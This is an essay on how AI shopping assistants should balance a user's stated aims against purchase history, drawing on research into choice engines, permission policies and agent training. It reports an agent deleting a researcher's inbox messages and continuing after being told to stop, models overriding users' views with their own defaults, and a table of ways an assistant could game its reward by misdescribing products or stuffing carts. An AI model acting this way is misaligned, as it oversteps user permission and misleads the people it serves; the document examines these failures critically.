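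A person's stated aim may also have come from the assistant. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that people's preferences can change through repeated interaction with an AI system, so developers can't treat them as fixed in advance. If Ruth asks for less sugar after weeks of prompting from her assistant, her request still authorises the assistant to act, but it is weaker evidence of what she originally wanted.

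### Choice engines

Sunstein's *Brave New World?* (2024) has since proposed a more active role for AI, as a *choice engine*. A choice engine asks people about themselves and their preferences, then recommends what they ought to choose. Someone might say they want a laptop under $1,200 that weighs less than three pounds. A more ambitious engine would also correct for missing information and for biases such as present bias.

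He argues mainly that measures which treat everyone alike often reach the wrong people. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on people without self-control problems than on people with them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and in one large sample the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. Such a measure could improve the average diet and still do harm overall, if the people who change already ate well and the rest just feel ashamed. An engine with information about each user could leave alone those who already eat well and help the others.

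Sunstein thinks the potential gains are large because people neglect the future in many kinds of purchases. One study he cites found that car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. He acknowledges that calling this a mistake assumes that a person should care about their later self as the same person. That assumption seems reasonable for Ruth, who brought up her future health herself.

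A choice engine may simply offer a menu, or it may add obstacles such as extra clicks and "are you sure?" messages, which Sunstein counts as moderately paternalistic. A highly paternalistic engine blocks the options it rates as bad. This scale measures how forceful the engine is, not whether the user authorised the intervention. A lock on crisps is very forceful even if Ruth asked for it, and the assistant can act without her permission using very little force, for example by quietly moving cola to the second page for her own good.

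In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that choice engines can respect autonomy and dignity, partly by adapting to each person. He also warns that self-interested companies could use them to exploit people's biases, and calls for legal safeguards. A grocer that earns more from a $118 basket than from an $84 one has an obvious incentive to exploit shoppers' biases.

Cosmos Institute replies that a choice engine could do harm even if it worked as intended. The engine steers people towards what they would choose if well informed and free from bias, but someone has to define "bias". Ruth's evening cola could be a failure of self-control or a reasonable decision to enjoy the present. If the engine classifies it for her, she may come to accept its standard as her own and feel that her judgement is improving.

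The essay also argues that people who rarely have to weigh options get worse at it. It cites a study in which high-school students who used ChatGPT did 48% better on practice work but 17% worse on later exams without it. This is decent evidence that help can interfere with learning, but people don't need to become experts at comparing products like dish soap. The argument about who sets the standard is stronger, and it applies mainly to inferred aims. When Ruth decides to cut down on sugar and her assistant finds the products, she has already made the decision that requires judgement.

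*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) challenges Sunstein's claim that nudges are inevitable because people always choose in some context. Many choices come out about the same however they are presented, and reliable framing effects are hard to find. Koralus also thinks that nobody designed many of the settings in which people choose, just as an old city may have a layout that nobody planned.

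A shopping assistant is a difficult case for this argument because its developer designs how it presents products, and some product has to come first. Sunstein is probably right that a default is unavoidable here, but the default can follow Ruth's stated preferences, or her usual purchases where she has stated none, rather than the developer's view of what is good for her.

Koralus would rather have AI systems help people think by asking questions, as Socrates did. Ruth might well benefit from such questions when she is deciding whether to change her diet, but she would find them exhausting every time she ran out of rice.

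### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish between a *delegate*, who votes as constituents would, and a *trustee*, who votes for what seems best for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in each role. They used simulated American voters and questions of public policy, so the results apply only loosely to shopping, but the results give some idea of what a model might do if a developer told it to pursue its user's long-term interests.

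The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies for 100 imaginary voters. In the delegate condition, a model read a biography and predicted how that person would vote on a policy. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for the person, in the short term and the long term, and a formula combined the scores. One version of the formula was

value = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

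where α is the weight on the short term. The model's vote went to the option with the higher value. Another version scored six five-year periods and discounted the later ones.

Suppose a model scores Ruth's options, giving cola 80 points in the short term and 40 in the long term, and sparkling water 50 and 60. Cola scores higher overall whenever α, the weight on the short-term score, is above 0.4. If the model gives cola a long-term score of 50 instead, that threshold falls to 0.25. With α at 0.3, the ten-point difference changes Ruth's drink from sparkling water to cola. Letting her set α would give her less control than it seems to, because the model still supplies the scores.

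Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own view of every policy, without reference to any voter. On contested policies, where experts don't broadly agree, trustee votes that favoured the long term matched the model's own view more often than delegate votes did.

| Votes matching the model's default on contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
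| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

One of the contested statements was that people should eat less meat to reduce the impact on the environment. With GPT-4o, agreement with the default on that statement rose from 69% to 100%. When the model assessed what was best for each of 100 different people, it gave its default answer every time.

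If a method gives everyone similar answers, the people who started furthest from those answers will move the most. This partly explains the larger shifts among Republican and low-income voters, but it doesn't make the shifts less of a problem for them, because the model has still overridden their views.

Trustee votes did move closer to expert opinion on issues where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, although GPT-4o mini was an exception. Fulay and colleagues count this as a benefit of the approach. But every model's default already matched the experts on those policies, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models reasoned better or fell back on their defaults again.

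The models are also old by late 2026, and newer ones may be better at keeping their default opinions out of judgments about a person's interests. Since the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their choices correctly or the trustees served them well. Even so, a developer who wants an assistant to serve its users' long-term interests should first test what the underlying model describes as a good diet.

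### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, says Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions within their own life. It also says Claude should consider the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, "without being paternalistic or dishonest", and should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", looking for the goal behind them.

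Most of the examples in this part of the document are about writing and programming. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way. It should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. In Ruth's case, this suggests that Claude should order the cola she asks for on Friday, perhaps after mentioning her low-sugar setting, and should mention a possible health problem instead of silently changing the basket.

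Two things make Claude's behaviour in a shop harder to predict. Under the constitution, Claude should respect reasonable product decisions by the companies that build on it, even when they give no reason, so a grocer's instructions would also affect what Claude does. Askell and colleagues also generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify.

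OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says it defines how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect user freedom and behave safely. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, describes balancing the user's autonomy against precautions to avoid facilitating harm or abuse. Buying two packs of cola is far from harmful or abusive, so Ruth's instructions would presumably prevail.

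Both companies' language favours doing what Ruth asks. Anthropic's gives more explicit weight to her long-term wellbeing, but neither company's general principles specify what a developer should do when a request conflicts with a standing instruction.

### When the stated aim looks wrong

If an assistant puts a user's stated aims ahead of their habits, it will sometimes have to serve an aim that seems bad for the user, so this priority probably needs some limits.

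Suppose Ruth asks for a month of groceries that provide no more than 800 calories a day. She has stated the aim, so the assistant would be authorised to carry it out, and refusing for her own good would be paternalistic. Refusing may still be right, because authorisation removes only one objection to an action, and a diet like this can be dangerous without medical supervision. Expert opinion on such diets is also fairly settled, so the assistant has less need to rely on a model's own idea of how people should live.

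If her purchase history shows that she normally buys about 2,000 calories a day for herself, the new target is a drastic change. But she may be following a doctor's plan or eating most of her meals at work, and the assistant can't see either, so it should say why it is concerned and ask. If it won't build the basket, it should tell her. Secretly adding more food would be worse than refusing, because she would be eating by a plan she didn't know about.

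An aim voiced under social pressure is harder to recognise. Perhaps Ruth asked for less sugar while sitting beside her sister, who often comments on her weight. If her sister typed the request, it isn't Ruth's aim. But if Ruth typed it herself, the assistant has good reason to think she meant it, and it would be presumptuous to conclude that she didn't just because she keeps buying cola.

The developers can make the aim easy to drop. Ruth should be able to cancel it in private, without giving a reason and without the assistant notifying anyone else on the account. If she can't, the assistant may end up enforcing her sister's wishes. Weekly reminders could also do more harm than good, since people who feel watched may feel ashamed of the cola without buying less of it. Sunstein's evidence on warning labels is a reason to let users turn off the reminders while keeping the aim.

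The word "unhealthy" may be misleading when applied to a poor household's groceries. A mother with two children and $50 a week for food might ask for healthier groceries, though her purchase history is full of instant noodles, white bread and sweetened cereal. An assistant could easily mistake these choices for a lack of self-control.

Suppose the family needs about 40,000 calories a week, so each dollar has to buy 800. If vegetables provide 200 calories per dollar, moving $10 from her usual food to vegetables leaves the family 6,000 calories short, which is about a day's food for all three of them. If the children refuse the vegetables, she loses the $10 as well. Her habit may be a sensible response to constraints that the assistant hasn't taken into account.

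Her stated aim should still count, because she wants healthier food and a developer has no right to assume that poor people don't mean it when they say so. But the assistant should respect her budget just as much, and her past orders show what she has managed to buy within it. It should look for changes that add nothing to the bill, such as a less sugary cereal at the same price or frozen vegetables on sale, and keep the noodles. If it can't find any, it should tell her that the healthier basket would cost more or contain less food, and let her choose.

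A trustee-like assistant would be especially risky for this family. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, low-income voters were among those whose votes moved most towards the model's default. If a model's standard for a good diet comes mostly from people who can afford one, it might recommend salmon and berries and treat the mother's refusal as another bad habit.

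## Setting a rule for following, asking and buying

Even if the developers of Ruth's assistant accept that her requests should usually take priority over her habits, they still need a rule that the software can apply to every order, including orders in weeks when she types almost nothing. They can choose from at least five rules, and a good assistant will probably use several of them on different parts of the same basket.

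### Five rules and how they fail

| Rule | Where it fits | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the request as a hard limit | Budgets, allergies, banned products | The assistant can't fill the basket, or the user keeps raising the limit |
| Use history only to fill gaps | Brands, sizes, quantities, foods the user never buys | The request changes almost nothing in the basket |
| Weigh the request against history | Ranking products that all meet the request | The user's basket changes for no reason she can see |
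| Ask the user | Real doubt about something that matters | The user approves everything, or stops answering |
| Hold the user to a commitment | The user wants help resisting a later choice | She cancels it at once, or buys the item elsewhere |

A hard limit excludes every basket that breaks it, however good it is otherwise. This suits a budget that Ruth can't exceed, or an allergy, where one mistake is far worse than a week of dull meals. But if prices rise and her staples alone cost $92, no acceptable basket fits her $90 limit, and the assistant has to go back to her. If she raises the limit three weeks in a row, she probably meant $90 as a target.

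If an assistant uses history only to fill gaps, someone has to decide what counts as a gap. Ruth's request for less sugary food leaves the brand of milk open. It doesn't mention cola either, so an assistant could swap her cereal, treat the request as met and reorder the cola because she usually buys it. Developers can catch this by checking whether the sugar in a user's baskets falls after the request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". That seems a sensible standard here, since a wrong guess about cola costs Ruth $16, while one about milk does little harm.

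A weighted mix is the hardest rule for a user to predict. Suppose the assistant scores each drink out of ten for how well it meets the request and how well it fits the history. Cola gets 0 and 10, and sparkling water gets 10 and 1. If both scores count equally, water wins by 5.5 to 5. If the developers lower the weight on the request from 50% to 45%, cola wins by 5.5 to 5.05, and the assistant goes back to adding cola for everyone with scores like Ruth's. A mix does little harm when the assistant is ranking three low-sugar cereals at similar prices, because Ruth would accept any of them.

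A commitment has to hold even when the user later asks to break it, so a sentence in the model's instructions may not be enough. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and continued after she told it to stop. If Ruth wants to be prevented from buying crisps, ordinary code should block the purchase at the checkout.

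### Why "under $90" works better than "cheap"

In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) tested which parts of a user's situation stop an agent from buying. They gave the agent a plausible product and asked how far it should go without checking, whereas most research on shopping agents tests whether they find the right product.

The researchers built their scenarios from real clothing and hotel reviews. Each involved a shopper with a recurring concern, such as shoes that are too narrow. In the basic version, everything favoured buying: the item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the concern, the price was normal, and the shopper could return the item. The researchers then usually changed one thing at a time. Fifteen annotators judged 270 cases as if the shopper's profile were their own. For each case, they chose the most they would let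 an agent do: not buy, ask first or buy automatically. The researchers then tested sixteen models from four vendors on the same kinds of choice.

Price barely affected the models' decisions as long as it was within the shopper's stated limit. Under neutral or permissive instructions, they went ahead 91% to 99% of the time, whether the item cost 12% of the limit or 90% of it. When the price was 20% above the limit, they went ahead 0.4% of the time. Even models that had always bought below the limit never bought above it.

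Taste had much less effect than the limit. When the scenario described the item as a poor match for the shopper's taste, the models went ahead 89% of the time. The annotators were more cautious but disagreed with each other. Of their judgements, 24% were against buying, 47% for asking first and 29% for buying automatically.

The test pushed the models towards buying. They had only one product to consider, so they couldn't pick a better match. Under their instructions, the user had delegated the purchase, and merely recommending the item would leave the task unfinished. An agent choosing among several products might give more weight to the user's taste.

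Ruth's "under $90" gives the assistant a spending limit, which "cheap" may not do. Shimizu and colleagues didn't test the word "cheap", but a model that treats $20 and $80 alike under a $90 limit seems unlikely to spend much less because of that word. The same result suggests that a limit alone won't make the assistant economise, so if Ruth wants to spend less than $90 when she can, she would need to say that too.

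The scenarios also stated how the price compared with the limit, so no model had to add anything up. A grocery assistant has to total 30 items, with discounts and a delivery fee. Ordinary software should do that sum. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, works this way. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves a set of constraints in advance, and the merchant must check the finished order against each one using conventional code, not a language model. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes constraints that limit which merchants the agent may use and list the products it may buy by ID.

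"Less sugary food" can't be written directly as a list of product IDs. Someone has to translate it first, perhaps into "at most one pack of cola a week, and no cereal with more than 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams". The translation will lose some of the meaning, but Ruth can read it and object.

### What "don't bother checking with me" gives away

Shimizu and colleagues also varied the user's standing instruction, from asking about any doubt to "don't bother checking with me". This affected whether the models held back, as well as how often they interrupted the user. In clothing scenarios where the product information didn't settle the shopper's concern, or reviews disagreed about it, every model held back under the most cautious instruction. Under the most permissive, they held back only 60% of the time on average. For items the shopper couldn't return, the rate fell from 92% to 17%.

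In 60% of the cases where the models went ahead with a purchase on weak evidence, they had marked that evidence as missing or conflicting in their own output. A second, cheaper model that checked only the evidence stopped all of these purchases. Under the most permissive instruction, it sent the user 181 requests for confirmation, compared with 657 under a policy of always confirming. The check was easy, because the researchers had built the weak evidence into the scenarios and the second model had little else to read.

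A user who types "just get it, don't ask" is probably thinking about notifications. An assistant should therefore have separate settings for how often it may interrupt and how much risk it may take.

### One person's line and another's

The annotators often disagreed about when an agent should buy. Their overall agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even when everything was in the item's favour, 37 of 63 judgements were against letting the agent buy it automatically.

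Some of that disagreement was consistent from case to case. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's judgements predicted whether that person would allow other automatic purchases, with a median accuracy of 79%. That is a modest improvement on always guessing each person's more common answer, which would have been right about 68% of the time. The model also did better than picking the best of 80 combinations of model and instruction for each person. Its accuracy didn't carry over between kinds of purchase. For the one annotator who judged every case, a model trained on clothes was right less than a third of the time on hotels, and the same was true in reverse. Ruth's willingness to let an agent buy shoes may therefore be a poor guide to whether she would let it buy groceries.

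The researchers then turned each annotator's judgements into a *policy card*, a short list of rules such as asking first when an item isn't returnable. They added the card to each model's instructions and counted how often the model made a purchase the annotator hadn't authorised.

| | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised purchases, best and worst model | 39% to 87% | 11% to 48% |
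| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 87% | 48% |
| Cases where the models asked first | 4% | 32% |
| Authorised purchases that the models failed to make | 15% | 36% |

Every model improved, by 35 percentage points on average. But the cards made the models more cautious in general, so they also held back on over a third of the purchases people would have let them make (last row). Shimizu and colleagues wrote the cards from the same cases they used in this test, so the results show that models can mostly follow a personal rule, but not that the rule would suit the person's next purchase.

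The annotators were acquaintances and colleagues of the researchers, and two became authors, though leaving those two out didn't change the main results. They were also playing a role and spending no money. Still, a policy card seems a good format for a shopping assistant. The assistant could draft Ruth's card from the 40 or so real items she will accept or change in a couple of weeks, instead of asking her to judge 40 imaginary baskets before her first order, which she wouldn't want to do.

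### When a question pays

Every question takes some of the user's attention, even if asking seems the safe choice. In an example with invented figures, there is an 80% chance that Ruth wants her low-sugar aim applied to this order. If the assistant wrongly follows her history, she loses $6, counting the wasted money and her annoyance. If it wrongly follows her aim, she loses $3. Answering a question is equivalent to losing $0.50.

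Following her history is wrong 80% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.8 × $6 = $4.80. Following her aim is wrong 20% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $3 = $0.60. Asking costs $0.50, assuming she gives the right answer. Asking is therefore better than following her aim, but only by ten cents, and nobody could estimate the inputs that precisely.

The sum looks very different over ten orders if the assistant remembers what she said.

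| Approach | One order | Ten orders |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the history | $4.80 | $48.00 |
| Follow the aim | $0.60 | $6.00 |
| Ask every time | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Ask once and remember the answer | $0.50 | $0.50 |

For a single order, asking Ruth is worthwhile only if the chance that she wants her aim applied is between about 8% and 83%. Outside that range, the assistant should act on its best guess. If one answer applies to ten orders, the range widens to between about 1% and 98%. An assistant should therefore ask readily about things that come up every week, such as who drinks the cola, and hardly ever about a single tin of tomatoes.

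The calculation is sensitive to careless answers. If Ruth taps the wrong reply one time in ten, asking about a single order costs $0.50 plus 0.1 × ($4.80 + $0.60), or $1.04, compared with $0.60 for following her aim without asking. Over ten orders, a remembered answer would cost $5.90 on average, only slightly less than the $6.00 for not asking, because the assistant would repeat any mistake ten times.

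By setting the losses at $6 for unwanted cola and $3 for missing cola, the developers have also judged that unwanted cola is twice as bad for Ruth. If the cola is for her son's birthday, the reverse may be true. The developers would get better figures from what she does after each kind of mistake, such as whether she complains, removes the item or makes a special trip to the shop.

Often the assistant doesn't need to ask. If Ruth reviews the cart before paying, it can make the change and put a note beside it: "Replaced cola with sparkling water. Undo?" She can ignore the note if she agrees. This doesn't work for automatic purchases, because nobody looks at the cart. An assistant that buys on its own therefore has to ask more questions than one that only fills the cart.

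### Answers that go out of date

Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to apply her aim, then changes her mind after the sixth order. If she never tells the assistant, the last four orders are wrong and cost her $12, or $12.50 including the original question. Asking every time would have cost $5.00. If she corrects the assistant after the first wrong order, the total is $3.50, or $4.00 if correcting it is as much trouble as answering a question.

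In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in simulations. Some agents could ask questions before acting, others could learn from corrections afterwards, and others could do both. All of them stored what they learned. The researchers then changed the simulated users' tastes, for example from Coke to Sprite. Agents that could only ask beforehand mostly stopped asking, because with an answer already stored, nothing looked uncertain to them.

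| Agent | Right choice after tastes changed, shopping | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 27% | 45% |
| Asks beforehand | 56% | 36% |
| Learns from corrections | 67% | 68% |
| Both | 70% | 69% |

In the household tasks, such as fetching someone a drink, an out-of-date memory was worse than none. Corrections fixed most of the problem, but the simulated shopper always responded to a mistake by naming the exact product feature that was wrong. Ruth is more likely to delete the cola without comment, or to put up with it. When she removes something, the assistant could offer two buttons, "not this week" and "not any more", and use her choice to decide whether to update its memory.

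Liang and colleagues also give the example of Kate, who likes Coke but prefers tea when she is sleepy. An agent that stored only "likes Coke" would then bring her the wrong drink. If Ruth answers that the cola is for her son, the assistant should store the reason with the answer, so that it can adjust its purchases when he leaves for college.

### Why so many people choose "ask"

Users can also set the rules themselves, but Yan's experiment suggests that many will put off the decision. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of errands. One group of 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 31 people chose it for spending.

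During the day, the agent tried seven things nobody had requested, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The group with rules let 60% of these through, nearly all by approving them when asked. People with no rules, who had to approve every action, let 40% through. Setting rules in advance seems to have made people less careful, perhaps because they assumed the system had already filtered out anything questionable.

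This is limited evidence, because Yan added participants to the group with rules after the first round of recruitment, so the assignment wasn't fully random, and nobody was spending real money. Approving an unrequested action also isn't always a mistake. Everyone in the group with rules who was asked about a call to the airport to confirm the flight approved it.

A shopper with present bias can give a different answer depending on when the assistant asks. If Ruth sets her cola rule to "ask me", she decides on Friday evening, when she can buy the cola with one tap. The assistant could instead ask on Monday, when she saves the setting, what it should do if she wants cola later in the week. She would then be choosing in advance, with no more effort than answering on Friday.

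### Preferences that change during the order

The calculation assumes that Ruth already knows the answer and only has to give it. *ACCORD* (2026) tested five models on shopping and travel tasks in which some of the user's preferences were less straightforward, and it distinguishes four kinds. For each kind, the table gives an example from Ruth's shopping and the average score (out of 1) that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models, got for meeting such preferences in the shopping tasks.

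| Kind of preference | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated: the user has it but hasn't mentioned it | Ruth can't stand oats | 0.80 |
| Flexible: the user would accept something else | She likes one brand of bread but isn't strict about it | 0.93 |
| Unachievable: nothing on offer meets it | She wants store-brand chicken, which has sold out | 0.82 |
| Triggered: it forms when the user sees an option | She notices a sugar-free cola and wants to try it | 0.23 |

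The model met every preference in only about a quarter of the shopping tasks. Its high score for flexible preferences is partly due to the scoring method, which gave an agent some credit even when it missed one. The low score for triggered preferences may exaggerate the problem, because the simulated shopper revealed such a preference only if the agent happened to mention the right detail. One example was a preference for a 19-serving tub of protein powder, which few real people would have. The same model scored 0.65 in the travel tasks, where it chose from about 14 options for each booking instead of over a million products.

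The researchers also told the models to consider, before every step, whether they were unsure about the user's preferences. This hardly changed the stronger models' results. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it often ran out of turns, and the share of shopping tasks it completed fell from 72% to 56%. These models were at least about a year old by late 2026, and newer ones may judge better when to ask. Even so, a developer shouldn't expect an instruction to "ask when unsure" to replace a rule for when to ask.

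Each kind of preference needs a different response. The assistant can infer many unstated preferences from the purchase history. For example, 20 orders without oats suggest that Ruth doesn't want them. When a preference is flexible, the assistant can choose and leave a note. When it can't meet a preference, it should say so and offer the nearest alternatives, because only Ruth knows whether she would rather have a more expensive chicken or none. Questions won't uncover a triggered preference, so the assistant has to show her a few options, though a seller could choose those options to suit its own interests.

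### Scope, expiry and withdrawal

A standing instruction needs a *scope*, meaning the purchases it covers. Ruth's $90 limit could apply to the Monday order or to everything she buys that week, and it may or may not include delivery. "Less sugary food" may or may not cover her son's drinks. The assistant can settle most of these questions by stating its interpretation when she saves the instruction. Similarly, for purchases made in the user's absence, AP2's documentation requires the agent to repeat back its understanding of what to buy and the user to approve it.

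When two instructions overlap, the assistant needs a way to choose between them. Yan's prototype applies the most restrictive one. That works well when a nut allergy conflicts with a list of favourite snacks. It works less well if "nothing over $5" stops Ruth from buying her usual chicken, so the assistant should point out the conflict when she saves the second rule. A rule also depends on how the software classifies the items it covers. Yan's prototype used a language model to sort software tools into categories, and a simulated "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked. A ban on sugary drinks could similarly miss a sweetened iced tea.

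Services differ widely in how long an instruction lasts. AP2 recommends that permission to buy should expire as soon as the task allows, and the sample permission in its documentation lasts an hour. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon Rufus price alerts*, an Auto Buy request on Rufus, Amazon's earlier assistant, lasted up to six months unless the customer cancelled it. Amazon notified the customer when it placed the order and allowed 24 hours to cancel. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* adds that customers first had to tick a box labelled "Auto Buy". Ticking the box shows that they agreed at the time, but they may no longer want the product five months later, and a customer who misses the notification won't know about the order until it arrives.

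Permissions and restrictions should expire differently. A user whose permission to buy lapses too early misses a bargain and can renew the permission, but if a restriction lapses without warning, the assistant may buy something harmful.

| Instruction | When it should end | What the assistant does then |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy these headphones if they drop to $75" | After the purchase, or after a few weeks | Stops watching and offers to renew |
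| "Keep the weekly shop under $90" | When Ruth changes it | If prices make it unworkable, shows her the lowest total it can reach |
| "Less sugary food" | When Ruth drops it, with an occasional check | Keeps applying it until she answers |
| "No nuts, my son is allergic" | Only when she removes it explicitly | Confirms the removal with her |

Users should be able to withdraw an instruction at least as easily as they gave it, though the allergy is a reasonable exception. Once Ruth drops her low-sugar aim, the assistant should also stop treating the baskets it built around that aim as evidence of her habits.

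### When the user who banned cola asks for cola

Ruth has a standing instruction not to buy cola, but on Friday she asks for two packs. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises how OpenAI's models should rank instructions of equal authority, with explicit ones before implicit ones, then later ones before earlier ones. By that order, Friday's request overrides both her purchase history and her standing instruction. In the April 11 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), user history can override only the company's weakest defaults, which it calls guidelines.

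For an ordinary ban, this is a good result for Friday's order, but it doesn't settle what should happen next week. The assistant should treat the request as a single exception and keep the ban. If Ruth has changed her mind for good, she has to ask for cola once more. If the assistant wrongly deletes the ban, cola could return to her basket every week without her noticing. Amazon already lets customers make this distinction for regular deliveries. They can tell Alexa for Shopping to skip the next one or to change the schedule to every three months.

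If she asks for cola three Fridays in a row, the assistant should ask whether she still wants the ban, preferably on Monday morning. Her answer will apply to many orders, so the question is worth asking.

A commitment needs the opposite treatment. Suppose Ruth wrote, "No cola after Monday, even if I ask." If the assistant follows her latest instruction, this lock will fail when she needs it. If she asks for cola on Friday, the assistant should refuse, remind her that she set the lock and show her how to cancel it. When she sets the lock, she could choose to have any cancellation take effect the next morning. The delay gives the craving time to pass, and leaving her in control keeps the lock from becoming paternalistic.

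The lock needs an immediate override for emergencies, since someone with diabetes may need a sugary drink quickly when their blood sugar is low.

### Ruth's order under the chosen rule

The developers could combine these rules in the following order:

1. Enforce any number or ban that the user has stated, using ordinary code.
2. Turn vaguer aims into something the user can check, and apply them.
3. Use past orders to decide whatever is still open.
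4. Ask only when the answer could change the basket and is worth more than the interruption, and store the answer with its reason.
5. Leave the basket for the user to approve, unless she has given permission to buy that covers this order and hasn't expired.

On Monday, the assistant starts with Ruth's usual basket, which costs $118 at the same invented prices as before. Switching her staples to store brands cuts their cost from $78 to $66. Past orders can't show who drinks the cola, and the answer will matter every week, so the assistant asks. Ruth replies that it's for her son and that one $8 pack is enough. The assistant stores that as "one pack a week, for her son".

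Plain oats would be the cheapest breakfast, but she has never bought them, so the assistant picks a less sugary cereal for $6. It replaces the cookies and ice cream with $9 of fruit and leaves a note saying so. The total is $89.

Then the store-brand chicken sells out, and her usual brand would take the total to $93. The assistant can't exceed the limit, so it swaps the fruit for a $5 bag of apples, which brings the basket back to $89. It explains the change beside the basket and offers to keep the original fruit and leave out the chicken instead. Ruth keeps the apples and pays.

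On Friday evening, she asks for two more packs of cola. She has saved the low-sugar aim but no lock, so the assistant adds them. Because she never said whether the $90 limit covers extra orders, it mentions that the packs cost $16 and would bring the week to $105. She says the limit is only for the Monday shop, and buys the cola. The assistant saves her answer and marks the two packs as an exception, so next Monday's basket has one pack again.

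## Training an agent to apply the rule

Ordinary code can limit Ruth's Monday order to $90, but it can't determine whether a sweetened yoghurt counts as sugary food, or whether her old orders matter to a new request. A language model has to make those judgements, and putting the rule in its instructions may not be enough for it to make them well. Developers can also train the model, often in two steps. In *fine-tuning*, they give it examples of good answers to imitate. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces several answers to the same request, each answer gets a score, called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developers have to choose the examples and decide whose judgement sets the reward and when to collect that judgement.

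### Examples with a conflict in them

A model needs examples of conflicts between requests and habits to learn how to settle them, and ordinary shopping logs contain few clear ones. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, collected 8,249 cases from JD.com's shopping assistant in which the customer's reaction showed that an answer had fallen short. A language model sorted the cases by type. In about 8%, the customer complained that the assistant had ignored a requirement they had already stated. In about 66%, the customer added a requirement that the assistant could have worked out from their profile, the context or common sense. A model trained on logs like these would learn more about filling in missing requirements than about settling conflicts.

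Developers can also generate training examples. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents about 1,200 shopping scenarios and over 2,000 invented customer profiles, which divide requirements into hard, soft and negotiable. An AI model plays the customer and may change the budget, reject a suggestion or override an earlier preference partway through. These scenarios are designed for testing agents, but developers could use similar ones for training.

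To teach the rule for Ruth's cola, the training examples should come in sets that differ only in her standing instruction. In each example, she has the same order history and asks for two packs of cola on Friday. The agent should add them if she has no standing instruction or only a saved low-sugar aim, and refuse if she has a lock. Without the lock examples, a model could score perfectly by learning to always obey the latest message.

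### Four rewards for one order

Ruth's assistant could fill her Monday order based on her history, her request, or a mix of the two. It could also order the $89 basket it put together after asking who drank the cola. The basket based on her request and the one based on the mix both contain plain oats, which she can't stand.

The table scores these baskets under four possible rewards. The ratings are invented. The first row assumes that she would repeat her usual order if left alone, and it gives half a point for a partial match, such as one pack of cola instead of two.

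| Reward | History, $118 | Request, $84 | Mixed, $88 | After asking, $89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with her next purchase (out of 4 lines) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Her approval at checkout (out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Cut in sugary spending, if the total is under $90 | $0 | $40 | $29 | $26 |
| Her verdict three weeks later (out of 5) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Each reward leads the agent to pick a different basket. At checkout, Ruth likes the mixed basket because it has a few treats and the oats look like a fresh start, but three weeks later the oats are in the bin. The request basket does even worse, because she has also been buying her son's cola at the corner shop.

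An assistant could also score well on any of these rewards without doing Ruth much good.

| Reward | How an assistant could game it |
|---|---|
| Next purchase | Fill the cart with things she won't bother to remove, which then count as her purchases |
| Approval at checkout | Describe sugary products as healthy, or leave out bad news |
| Stated aim | Leave out food she needs, since an empty basket costs nothing and has no sugar |
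| Later verdict | Ask for it on a good day, or never suggest anything she might dislike |

### What purchases teach

The next purchase is the easiest reward to collect, because every sale provides one. Zhang and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 6,300 JD.com conversations that had ended in a purchase. For each conversation, the model ranked products, and the reward depended on the rank of the product the customer had bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. The reward was 0 if that product was missing and −1 if the answer broke the required format.

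After training, the model ranked the purchased product first 41% of the time, up from 27%. In one case, a customer wanted a birthday present for a friend. The untrained model mostly offered skincare, while the trained one put a box of preserved roses first, which the customer had bought.

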